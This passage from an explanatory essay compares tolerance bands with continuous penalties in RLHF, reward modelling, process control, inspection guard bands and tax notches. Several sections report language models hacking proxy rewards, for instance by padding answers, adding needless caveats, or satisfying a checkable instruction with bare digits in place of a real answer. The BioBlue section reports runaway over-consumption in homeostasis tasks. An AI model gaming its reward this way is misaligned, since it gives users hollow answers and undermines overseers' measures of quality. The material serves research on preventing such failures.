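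They give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these replies at 1 and 2. If β is 1 and the reward equals the user's values, training raises the share of neutral replies to only 23%, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. If the rewards are instead 0 and 3, the share rises to 69%, and the average value to the user rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

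The best threshold for each prompt is the average value of the finished model's replies to it. In the example, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two replies. Replies worth less than the average lower it and replies worth more raise it, so the best reward pushes the former down and the latter up as far as the bound allows.

This is a mathematical argument for a reward that is flat above a threshold, but it assumes that the score measures what the user wants. Only the bound B protects against errors in the score. Fu and colleagues tried a curve closer to a step, a sigmoid that stays nearly flat at first and then rises steeply around 3 points above the reference. The model learned slowly and later began to hack the reward. The curve was steep at high scores, where the reward model was least reliable. PPO also moves a model gradually, whereas the theorem assumes the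 model goes straight to the optimum. Wang and colleagues themselves relax the step in practice because the exact solution can be too restrictive.

### Limiting what causes the error

A limit on the total score restricts real improvement as well as exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to separate the two. Using Llama-2-7B, they reconstructed the reward that a trained model appeared to be following and split it into many features. They then used a small set of known examples of hacking to find features, such as padding and needless caveats, that were unusually active in those cases.

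The researchers compared several remedies in a test with a known gold score. Ordinary PPO on the proxy reached 3.52, and clipping the whole reward raised this only to 3.72. Subtracting a penalty for every unit of the hacking features gave 4.38, and putting a ceiling on those features, with no penalty below it, gave 4.35. The penalty and the ceiling were also close on the other measures, each slightly ahead on some. In this experiment, choosing the right quantity to limit mattered far more than choosing the shape of the limit. However, the method required perhaps 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so the researchers had to know what it looked like.

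Dai and colleagues limited a model to tokens that fit the data used to train its reward model. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token outside that data and leaves other tokens' values unchanged, so it works like a tolerance band around familiar text, within which a higher score is always better. For answers made only of tokens that fit the data, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons. For other answers it agreed on 58%, not far above chance.

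This band kept improving the gold score at KL divergences where models with an ordinary KL penalty had already started to get worse. The KL penalty applies to every departure from the original model, including departures that the reward model scores accurately. However, the two methods measure departure differently, so the band's advantage may come from its better measure rather than from the absence of a penalty inside the band.

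Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a two-sided band directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A model can pass this check without answering the question. Given that instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the large models they examined, replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Judges rated the quality of its answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 without the instruction.

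To discourage this, the researchers measured how likely the original model would be to give each answer if it saw only the question. Rewarding that likelihood without limit made models repeat predictable phrases, so they set a range for each prompt using two answers from the original model. The lower edge is the likelihood of the answer it gives when it sees the instruction, and the upper edge is the likelihood of the answer it gives when it doesn't. An answer that passes every check earns a reward of 1 if its likelihood is below the range, 1.1 if it is inside and 0 if it is above.

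Across five versions of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary training raised the share of instructions followed from 27% to 45%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. With the band, the share rose to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.59. The band protected quality but gave up more than half the gain in following instructions. The repeated phrases show that likelihood needs an upper limit, but not whether the reward should be flat below it.

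### Where to put the limit

This method sets separate limits for each prompt, so it doesn't need a single proxy point. The limits still rest on the assumption that the original model answers the plain question well. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose system in advance.

Suppose again that a proxy score is true quality plus error. Maier and colleagues consider only the models with the very highest scores. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, these models are mostly good, and further optimization helps. If extreme error is more common, most of them score highly because of error, and further optimization may reduce quality without limit. A developer can't tell which case applies without knowing how true quality is distributed, and nobody can write down a formula for everything people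 want from an AI system. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

The mathematical results behind this cover particular families of distributions, and the claim that the harmful case is a plausible default is a judgement. The argument also doesn't rule out finding the breaking point during training. Moskovitz and colleagues built a version of their method that does this within one run, by periodically checking true quality and moving the thresholds toward better results. It performed well, though some runs settled on a lower peak than the best available. The method needs a trustworthy measure of quality. If the only measure is human approval, it will find the peak of approval, which may come later than the peak of quality.

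Small experiments may also help set the limit for larger ones. Gao and colleagues could predict peak quality for different sizes of proxy reward model. With the proxy fixed, quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But a limit on divergence doesn't carry over from best-of-n sampling to reinforcement learning, which diverges far more for the same improvement.

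The curves from Gao and colleagues also show how much gain is lost when the limit is misplaced. Let x be the distance d at which training stops, divided by the distance at which gain peaks. The share of the best possible gain is then x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| Stopping distance, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
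| 0.8 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

Near the peak, a small error in either direction loses little of the improvement, for the same reason that Taguchi's loss is small near the target. A large error is more harmful when training stops too late, because the model can end up much worse than it was at the start, whereas stopping too soon can at worst give up the improvement. A trainer who is unsure of the peak should therefore aim below it, and a margin of 20% would sacrifice only a few per cent of the gain.

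These figures, like nearly all the evidence on limits, come from small models. The constrained methods were first tested on GPT-2, and the later training comparisons used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models won't necessarily be safer. When trained with PPO on the raw score, Gemma2-9B began hacking its reward after about 1,500 steps, compared with about 10,000 for Gemma2-2B, even though the larger model had a lower learning rate.

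The best limit depends on how well the trainer knows the proxy score at which answer quality peaks. If the trainer knows that score, a two-sided pull toward it keeps other goals from pushing the model past it. If the target is too high, the pull drives the model into overoptimization, while a fixed ceiling set too high only fails to prevent it. A saturating reward needs no exact limit, but it leaves some incentive to raise the score, so the trainer still has to check the answers and decide when to stop training.

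## How effort is divided among several goals

An agent with several goals and limited effort has to choose which deviation to work on. Suppose one quantity is 8 units from its target and another is 2 units from its own. The tolerance band extends 3 units on either side of each target, and each unit of effort removes one unit of deviation. The table gives the deviations that remain if the agent minimizes its total penalty and uses effort only where this lowers the penalty.

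| Effort available | Goalpost loss | Dead-zone penalty | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 8 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 5 units | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 6 units | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 10 units | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Under quadratic loss with k = 1, moving the first quantity from 8 to 7 units off target reduces the loss by 15, while moving the second from 2 to 1 reduces it by only 3. An agent with 6 units of effort spends them all on the first quantity, leaving both quantities 2 units off target. Under a dead-zone penalty, it stops after 5 units, when the first quantity reaches the edge of the band at 3, and can spend the sixth on something else. Using the sixth unit on the first quantity would lower the quadratic loss from 13 to 8, but that effort is wasted if a deviation of 3 does no more harm than a deviation of 2.

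When effort is scarce, the two penalties can lead to the same result. Suppose a third quantity is 4 units off target and the agent still has 6 units of effort. Under quadratic loss, it ends with deviations of 3, 2 and 3. Under a dead-zone penalty, it ends with the same deviations, because bringing everything inside the band takes exactly 6 units.

Quadratic loss directs effort to the largest deviation because it squares deviations, not because it counts all of them. If the penalty were plain distance, each unit of effort would reduce it by 1 wherever the agent applied it. An agent with 6 units could then leave the original two quantities at 2 and 2 or at 4 and 0, and the total penalty would be 4 either way. A dead-zone penalty that grows linearly likewise gives the agent no reason to prioritize one quantity over another when both are outside the band. A designer who wants a band but also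 wants the agent to start with the worst deviation can square the distance beyond the band's edge.

An agent with quadratic loss will also stop short of the target if its objective penalizes effort. If the penalty is 6 per unit of effort, moving a quantity from 4 to 3 is worthwhile because it reduces the quadratic loss by 7, but moving it from 3 to 2 reduces that loss by only 5. The agent stops at 3 and 2, as it would with the band. If the penalty on effort falls to 4 per unit, the agent continues to 2 and 2. With the dead-zone penalty, it would stop at 3 however small the penalty on effort became.

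### Pupils far below the pass mark

With 4 units of effort, an agent under goalpost loss has no reason to work on the first quantity, which would move from 8 to 4 units off target and still be outside the band. The agent would do better to spend one unit on a quantity 4 units off target, which it can bring inside. A dead-zone penalty gives the agent a reason to work on the first quantity, because moving it from 8 to 4 reduces the penalty from 5 to 1.

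Schools face goalpost loss when officials judge them by the number of pupils who pass a test. A teacher can improve the school's result by helping a pupil who is just below the pass mark, but not by helping one who will fail anyway. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores in Chicago's public schools after two such reforms, the district's in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act's in 2002. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. An earlier version of the study (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) found only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest pupils.

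Goalpost loss would produce this pattern, but the study measured scores rather than teachers' time, and the weakest pupils might have gained less even from an equal share of extra teaching. The pass marks were more demanding in some grades and years than in others, however. From comparing the reforms, Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

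The evidence from Chicago is a stronger objection to an all-or-nothing penalty at the pass mark than to ignoring differences in scores above it. If a school were penalized for each point by which a pupil fell short, it would have a reason to help the weakest pupils, even if points above the mark earned nothing. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, instead proposes replacing the single pass mark with an index of as many performance categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to the level they have reached.

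With many categories, a school gets credit for moving a pupil from very weak to weak, but it may still neglect that pupil. If every point of improvement counts the same, a school that wants the most points will teach whoever improves fastest. To favour the weakest pupils, the index would have to weight improvements at the bottom more heavily, as quadratic loss does for large deviations.

### Deming's funnel

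Penalizing every deviation doesn't mean that someone should correct every deviation. Deming illustrated this with a funnel experiment. As the Deming Institute describes it, an experimenter drops marbles through a funnel onto a paper target, moving the funnel to try to get later marbles closer. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still.

One natural rule, which Quality Digest quotes from Deming's *Out of the Crisis*, is to move the funnel after each drop by the distance the marble missed, in the opposite direction. Suppose the funnel starts over the target and drop k has a random error eₖ, independent of the others and with variance σ². The first marble lands at e₁, so the experimenter moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble lands at e₂ − e₁, and the same correction takes the funnel to −e₂. From the second drop onward, each landing point is

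eₖ₊₁ − eₖ,

whose variance is 2σ². Correcting every random deviation in full has doubled the variance. (Quality Digest puts the increase in variability at about 50%, but the variance rises by 100% and the standard deviation by 41%.)

Smaller corrections do less damage but still increase the variance. If the experimenter moves the funnel by a fraction g of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − g). With g at 0.2, the variance is 11% higher than if the funnel had stayed still.

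Some rules are much worse. One, listed in Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, places the funnel directly over the spot where the last marble landed. Each error then adds to all the earlier ones, so the variance after n drops is nσ². By the hundredth drop, the standard deviation is ten times what it would have been if the funnel had stayed in place.

Deming called this mistake tampering, which Reshef defines as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events. Tampering with the funnel doubles the average quadratic loss along with the variance, so anyone trying to minimize that loss would leave the funnel alone. Tampering is therefore not an argument against quadratic loss.

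The funnel experiment also doesn't support using specification limits to decide when to act. The Deming Institute's examples of tampering include adjusting a process because one result fell outside its requirements. If the miss was random, moving the funnel is a mistake even when the marble landed far from the target.

### Processes that drift

The funnel is an unusual process because its true aim never changes. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that control can increase variance, but says this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. A chemical reactor may drift as its raw materials change, and an operator who never adjusts it will eventually be far off target. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, use simple examples to show that the best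 control scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds, and the costs.

A standard model of a process with both noise and drift is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + aₜ − θaₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the deviation at time t if nobody adjusts anything, aₜ is a new random shock with variance σ², and θ is between 0 and 1. A share 1 − θ of each shock stays in the process, and the rest disappears after one period. With θ = 1 nothing stays, so the process behaves like the fixed funnel. With θ = 0 every shock stays.

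If an operator cancels each deviation in full, the next deviation is aₜ₊₁ − θaₜ, whose variance is (1 + θ²)σ². That is double the minimum when θ is 1, as with the funnel, and equal to the minimum when θ is 0. For values in between, the best correction is the share of the shock that will persist, 1 − θ. With θ = 0.8, the operator should correct 20% of each deviation, which brings the variance to σ². Correcting all of it would make the variance 64% higher, and correcting none would let the process drift without limit.

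### When to leave a drifting process alone

That rule assumes adjustments are free. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace the alternative to a 1963 paper by the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. In a chemical process, being off target usually costs much more than adjusting. But each adjustment to a machine tool can be expensive, and it costs the same whatever its size. Box and Jenkins added this fixed cost to quadratic loss and showed that the cheapest policy over a long run has a band. The operator uses past measurements to forecast the next deviation, does nothing while the forecast stays within the band, and cancels the whole forecast deviation once it goes outside.

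The loss itself has no band here. It counts every deviation, including those that the operator decides to leave alone.

A rough calculation shows where the limits come from. Suppose the forecast deviation changes each hour by a random step with standard deviation s, and the operator adjusts whenever it gets more than L from zero. If the steps are small compared with L, the forecast takes about L²/s² hours to reach a limit, and its average square along the way is about L²/6. If an adjustment costs C, the average cost per hour is

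kL²/6 + Cs²/L².

Widening the limits increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

L = (6Cs²/k)^(1/4).

With k = 1, s = 0.1 and C = 100, L is about 1.6 and the operator adjusts roughly every 250 hours. The table compares this policy with others. It leaves out the loss from unpredictable shocks, which is the same for every policy.

| When the operator adjusts | Loss from drift, per hour | Cost of adjusting, per hour | Total |
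|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Beyond 1.6 units | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Beyond 5 units | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Beyond 10 units | 17 | 0.01 | 17 |

The factory that paid 100 to replace a bad part did so only when the deviation exceeded 10 units. These limits are much narrower because replacing a part prevents one loss, while adjusting a machine reduces the loss in every hour that follows. Del Castillo and Göb report a related finding by Crowder that, in production runs of fixed length, the limits widen as the end approaches because an adjustment has less time to reduce the loss. In the last hour an adjustment can prevent only one hour's loss, so the limit is 10 again.

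Because of the fourth root in the formula, the best limits aren't very sensitive to the cost of adjusting, and they double only when an adjustment becomes sixteen times as expensive. An operator can also choose limits without assigning any costs, by comparing the average time between adjustments with the increase in mean squared error. *Statistical Control by Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment* (Box and Luceño, 1997) covers both quantities. In the example with θ = 0.8, accepting a 10% increase in mean squared error allows the operator to adjust about once every 15 periods instead of every period. *Choice of Repeated and Bounded Adjustment Schemes* (Luceno, Puig-Pey and Gonzalez, 1996) offers a numerical method for the same comparison that also includes how often measurements are needed.

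Del Castillo and Göb also describe work by Jensen and Vardeman, who found that something like a band is best even when adjustments are free, provided they are inaccurate. Correcting a tiny deviation with an imprecise control may well leave the process further from its target. The limits needn't be symmetric either. *Dead band adjustment charts with asymmetric off-target costs, deterministic process drift* uses a different limit on each side when the process drifts steadily in one direction or when losses are greater on one side of the target.

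When one adjustment can correct two quantities at once, a separate band for each is not the best rule. Del Castillo and Göb conjecture that the best rule is to leave both alone while they stay inside a circle around the target, with each quantity measured in units of its typical drift. (They use a square turned on its corner instead, because a circle makes the mathematics difficult.) With a circle of radius 5, the operator would adjust when both quantities are 4 units off, since their combined distance from target is about 5.7. With separate bands of 5 units on either side of target, the operator would not adjust, even though the total squared deviation is 32, compared with 25 when one quantity is at the edge of its band and the other is on target. If each quantity drifted independently and needed its own adjustment, separate bands would be right.

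A continuous loss can therefore lead to the same behaviour as a tolerance band, and an observer might not be able to tell which one the operator was using. But as adjustments become cheaper, an operator minimizing quadratic loss will narrow the limits, while one with a tolerance band in the objective will keep treating everything inside the band as equally good. The same applies to Pihlakas's homeostatic agents, whose squared penalties have no band.

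### Language models with two levels to maintain

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether language models can hold quantities near their targets over a long series of decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

In the simplest version, a model manages one level inside an imaginary body. At each step it chooses how much to consume, which raises the level, and the level also changes randomly by −5 to +3. A deviation of up to 10 units from the target carries no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty is ten times the whole deviation, so it jumps from 0 at 10 units to 110 at 11. Each unit consumed also earns one point, so the total reward still varies slightly inside the band. The models receive these rewards as separate numbers, along with the full history of the run, and are told in their instructions that small deviations carry no penalty.

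Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, each with its own target, some runs went badly wrong. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 10 units of target in the early steps and again around step 40, then let one of them climb to more than 200 above. In another, it consumed 15, 20, 25 and 30 units on successive steps and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until one level was 10,978 above target. Near the end of that run, it consumed 325 units in a single step, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of nearly 110,000.

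Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to an agent that maximizes one quantity without limit, and they stress that the models often behaved sensibly for many steps before failing. In a separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models usually don't recover once they start to fail. One explanation they suggest is that the models were copying patterns in their own earlier answers. That fits the escalating run better than maximization does, because the model in that run raised its consumption by five units at a time. The instructions set no upper limit on consumption, so a model maximizing it could have chosen a million units at the first step.

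The band's width doesn't seem to be the cause, because the models also failed at a task with a much narrower band. They had to divide up to 10 units per step between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. Each stock had the kind of logarithmic reward that Pihlakas suggests for resources, and a penalty applied whenever the stocks were more than 1 unit from their average. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything it harvested into the first stock and finished with 1,076 and 154. Its harvest rewards totaled about 254 points, while an even finish would have earned about 337, and the imbalance penalty had reached 460 points per step by the end. A hint that balancing the stocks was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

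These results don't show whether continuous penalties work better than tolerance bands. Both models date from 2024, and they were following instructions rather than learning from either kind of penalty. The published tables also show selected failures rather than a failure rate. Researchers could compare the two directly by training copies of one agent that differ only in the penalty, limiting each copy's effort so that it can't correct every deviation, and recording which ones it leaves.

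## What happens at the edge of the band

An agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes in a tolerance band will choose among them based on whatever else it cares about. If outcomes near one edge take fewer resources to reach, it will settle at that edge.

Suppose a factory has a target of 100 and limits of 90 and 110, and each unit of output costs 4. If the factory never breaks its limits, its cheapest choice is 90, which saves 40 compared with 100. Under quadratic loss, it minimizes

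k(y − T)² + cy,

where c is the cost per unit. The slope of this total is 2k(y − T) + c, which is zero at

y = T − c/(2k).

With k = 1 and c = 4, that is 98. Moving from 100 to 98 saves 8 in costs and adds 4 to the loss. Moving on to 97 would save another 4 but add 5 to the loss.

| Cost per unit | Firm limits only | Quadratic loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 4 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
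| 30 | 90 | 85 | 90 |

With firm limits, a trivial cost moves the output as far as a large one. Quadratic loss weighs the cost against the deviation, but a high enough cost takes the output past the limit. (The cheap edge can also be the upper one, as for a language model that scores better with longer answers and has a token limit.)

How well the band limits a system depends on how fast the penalty grows past the edge. The dead-zone penalty from the first example, d − 10, rises by 1 per unit, so a factory that saves 4 for each unit it doesn't make would cut its output to zero. If the penalty is instead the square of the distance past the edge, the factory stops cutting at 88 units.

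A fixed penalty can make behaviour change suddenly. Suppose the penalty is 365 for any output outside the limits. If each unit costs 4 to make, the factory makes 90 units for 360. If the unit cost rises to 4.1, those units cost 369, so making nothing and taking the penalty is cheaper. Output falls from 90 to 0, while under quadratic loss it would fall from 98 to 97.95.

### Guard bands

If a factory aims exactly at a limit and its errors are equally likely in either direction, half its items will fall outside. A factory that knows this will aim further inside. If its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and each item outside the limits costs 1,000, the best aim is about 93, where roughly one item in 800 falls outside the limits. With a standard deviation of 2, the best aim is about 95.6. Under quadratic loss, the best aim is 98 in both cases, because the errors add the same expected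 loss wherever the factory aims.

Measurement adds a further error, because an inspector sees a reading and not the true value. The usual remedy is a guard band, a strip just inside each limit where the inspector rejects readings even though they meet the specification. The standard method is in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the organization that harmonizes countries' rules on measuring instruments. If the reading is y, the lower limit is L and the reading's standard uncertainty is u, the probability that the true value is above L is

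Φ((y − L)/u),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. At the limit itself this is 50%. At 2u inside, it is 97.7%.

Laboratories usually set the guard band as a multiple of U, which is 2u. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists several common choices. The table shows them for limits of 90 and 110 with u = 1.

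| Width of guard band | Readings accepted | Highest risk that an accepted item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 to 110 | 50% |
| 0.83U | 91.7 to 108.3 | 5% |
| U | 92 to 108 | 2.5% |
| 1.5U | 93 to 107 | 0.16% |
| 3U | 96 to 104 | under one in a million |

With a poor instrument, an inspector may be able to accept readings in only a small part of the band. If u were 5, an inspector who wanted 95% confidence in every accepted item could accept only readings from 99 to 101.

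A guard band causes more good items to be rejected. OIML gives the example of a factory that makes 1,500-ohm resistors, which must be within 0.2 ohm of that value. The output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohm, so 10 resistors in 100 are bad. The inspector's meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohm, and the factory accepts only readings within 0.18 ohm of the target. Out of 100 resistors, it ships 84, one of them bad, and rejects 16, seven of them good. Without the guard band, it would ship about two bad resistors and reject about four good ones under the same assumptions. The guard band thus makes the factory scrap about three more good resistors for each extra bad one it catches.

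A better meter reduces both kinds of mistake. In another of the guide's examples, a centred process has a standard deviation of one sixth of the band's width, and there is no guard band. When the meter's uncertainty is an eighth of the band's width, 1.5% of output is good but rejected, and 0.1% is bad but accepted. Cutting the uncertainty to a fortieth of the width lowers those shares to 0.07% and 0.04%.

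A guard band moves the edge but leaves an incentive to operate near it. If the inspector accepts readings down to 93, a factory that pays for each unit of output will aim as close to 93 as its own errors allow. This makes inspection harder, because inspectors make wrong decisions most often when a process produces many items near the limits.

The same pull exists in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping the expected amount of something unwanted, such as collisions, below a limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the fact that if the limit affects which policy is best, the best policy lies exactly on the limit. Standard training methods often stop short of it and lose reward. The paper's method combines a step that raises reward while leaving the unwanted quantity roughly unchanged with a step that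 moves the policy toward the limit from either side. In a standard navigation test, it earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods it was compared with.

Like SITAlign's thresholds, this limit applies only to an average, so a developer who cares about individual runs should set it lower, as a guard band. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training is often unstable near the boundary, which is another reason to stay inside it. Their method uses a penalty that starts before the agent reaches the limit and increases progressively.

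### Learning near a cliff

Under goalpost loss, the penalty jumps at the edge of the band, while a dead-zone penalty starts at zero at the edge and rises with distance beyond it.

A penalty that jumps at the edge of the band is flat on either side of it, so a system that never varies its behaviour can't learn where the edge is. But most training relies on variation. Suppose a system's outputs are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and every output below 90 receives a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 1,000 × Φ((90 − m)/σ), which changes smoothly with m. The table shows how much it falls for each one-unit increase in m.

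| Average output | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.0015 | 48 |
| 90 | 399 | 80 |
| 95 | 0.0015 | 48 |

If each unit of output deducts 4 from the score, a system whose output varies with σ = 5 has a clear incentive to move from 85 back toward the band. With σ = 1 it has almost none, so the per-unit deduction pushes it further away. Training usually makes a system's behaviour less varied, so a cliff in the penalty can be easy to learn from early on and almost undetectable later, except right at the edge, where the signal is very strong.

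Researchers have found abrupt changes in reward at the edge of a band both harmful and helpful. The 2021 paper *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller that earns more reward the more directly a displacement points inward. The researchers considered this continuous scale important. If every move within some angle of the right direction had earned 1 and all others 0, the algorithm would have treated all bad moves as equally bad and had difficulty learning.

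*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026), however, reports that at CERN a simple stepwise reward reached the best settings faster than comparable continuous ones. The reward divides the loss into several bands. The agent receives a fixed penalty for every step it takes, and the penalty is smaller in bands closer to the target. Reaching the target gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The agent can learn which way to go from the change in penalty between bands, and it accumulates less penalty by reaching the target quickly. So a single cliff is hard to learn from because of the wide flat region around it, not the jump itself.

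A smooth reward can have the same problem. *Into My Arms* (2026), on robots that carry objects and people, uses rewards that fall smoothly with distance from a goal. If the reward curve is too wide, it has almost no slope where the robot starts, and if it is too narrow, the reward saturates too early. The researchers set the width so that the reward at the starting distance is 0.05 out of a maximum of 1, which avoids tuning it by hand.

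A single reward can fall abruptly at the edge of one band and gradually at the edge of another. In *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020), a simulated one-legged robot earns the product of two scores, one for keeping its torso at a height of at least 0.7 and one for moving forward at a speed of at least 2. The speed score falls gradually below 2, but the height score drops to zero below 0.7, so at a height of 0.69 the robot earns nothing however fast it moves. Above both thresholds, extra height and speed earn nothing more, so if standing lower were easier, the robot would have a reason to keep its torso just above 0.7.

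### How steep a ramp should be

A ramped penalty gives a system outside the band a direction to move, however far out it is. For example, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a dead-zone penalty that steers a system toward a target zone. Inside the zone, the penalty has no slope.

A ramp also tolerates some misses. Suppose the penalty rises by s per unit beyond the lower limit. Raising the average output by one unit costs c and saves about s on each output that falls outside. The factory will therefore raise its aim until

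share of outputs outside = c/s.

With c = 4 and a slope of s = 8, half the outputs fall outside the band. If errors are symmetric, this means the system aims exactly at the limit. Raising s to 40 reduces the share outside to a tenth, and reducing it to one in a thousand requires s = 4,000.

When a constraint function changes steeply as the policy changes, overly strong corrections can make the policy overshoot the boundary and swing back and forth across it during training. *CSPO* (2026), another method for constrained reinforcement learning, addresses this by scaling the correction to the steepness. It applies no correction when the policy already satisfies the constraint.

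A penalty with no upper limit can also cause problems. Fang and colleagues mainly used bounded rewards for their transit predictions because disruptions vary so much in length that subtracting the raw error would have made the training signal erratic and could have caused training to collapse. The unbounded version they kept for comparison counts an answer with no readable number as an error of δ, the tolerance. A model whose expected error is greater than δ therefore scores better by giving no readable number.

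### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Lambert's thermostat might learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. If the reading flickers between 69.9°F and 70.1°F, the heater will keep switching. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for starting and stopping. The heater could start at 68°F and run until the room reaches 72°F. Between those temperatures, it stays in its current state, on or off.

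Hysteresis reduces switching but lets the temperature swing across the whole range. It also makes the right action depend on the past. At 70°F the heater should be on if the room is warming up from 68°F and off if the room is cooling from 72°F. A learning system that receives only the temperature can't tell these cases apart, so its input must also include whether the heater is on. The same applies to a penalty that begins when output passes 110 and ends only when it returns to 105. An output of 107 would incur the penalty only if output had passed 110 and not yet returned to 105.

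Stauffer's colleagues at Ford followed a rule of this kind. They set machines at the high end of the specification, let tool wear carry the parts down to the low end over about an hour, and then reset the machines to the high end. With limits of 90 and 110 and steady wear, the average quadratic loss would be 33. Resetting to 100 would give the same average loss but require twice as many adjustments, so starting at the edge made sense. But with two adjustments an hour, they could have let the parts drift only from 105 to 95, which would have cut the loss to about 8. Their rule, like the inaction bands for drifting processes, determines when to act and doesn't measure loss.

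Inspectors sometimes use an intermediate zone without hysteresis. ILAC describes a scheme with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional results cover readings too close to the limit for confidence either way. The result depends only on the current reading, not the item's history, but a small change in the reading no longer turns a clear pass into a clear fail.

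### Cars just past the cutoff

Economists have studied cliffs in taxes, which they call notches. They call the start of a ramp, where the slope changes without a jump, a kink. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could get back 50% of up to $2,000 in savings, but with $30,001 they could get back only 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

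The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to new cars with poor fuel economy, falls in steps, dropping each time a car's rating rises from a figure ending in .4 miles per gallon to one ending in .5. The drop is about $800 on average and as much as $1,300. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. They found the same behaviour around the cutoffs in the fuel economy labels that new cars must carry.

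The tax steps bear little relation to the fuel saved. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 20.5 miles per gallon uses about 3 gallons less than one that gets 20.4, and its maker gets a tax cut that may be worth hundreds of dollars. A car that gets 21.4 saves another 25 gallons, but the tax stays the same. The tax therefore gives carmakers a strong reason to make the first improvement and none to make the second. The study is good evidence that manufacturers seek out edges when they can control the measured quantity precisely. It doesn't show that every tolerance band causes harm, because more fuel economy is always better here, so the tax shouldn't have had flat stretches at all.

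People can also satisfy a limit without changing what it was meant to control. Jerusalem charged a higher rate of property tax per square metre on apartments larger than 120 square metres. Slemrod relays an anecdote that some people bought two smaller adjoining apartments and knocked down the wall between them.

Lawmakers can replace a cliff with a gradual phase-out. Americans buying their first home could originally get an $8,000 credit, but lost all of it if their income was above a limit. When Congress extended the credit in 2010, it made the credit shrink gradually as income rose. Slemrod concludes that cliffs reduce welfare compared with smoother rules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice and understand. Specification limits in a contract have these same advantages.

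### When the edge is harmless

A defender of tolerance bands can reply that settling at the edge is fine if the limit is in the right place. If 90 really is as good as 100, a factory that makes 90 saves 40 and harms nobody, while quadratic loss would make it spend money for no benefit. Being off centre is also not a fault in itself, since the supplier of Ford's transmissions apparently gained from keeping its bores on the high side.

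This reply is correct when the limit already allows for error. ILAC notes that published standards often include a guard band in their limits, so a laboratory that adds its own will reject good items unnecessarily. If a structure fails below 80 and its designer sets the minimum at 90 to allow for errors of up to 10, aiming at 90 is safe. Aiming at the limit is unsafe if the limit is the point of failure, or if an agent treats the designer's margin as spare capacity and uses it up.

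The limits also need to have been set with items near the edge in mind. Engineers may choose limits from experience with a centred process, which produces few such items. If a normal process has limits three standard deviations from its target, only about 0.4% of its output falls within the last tenth of the distance from the target to either limit. Customers may not have complained because they rarely received these items. If an optimizer moves all production there, the earlier lack of complaints is no longer good evidence that the limits are safe.

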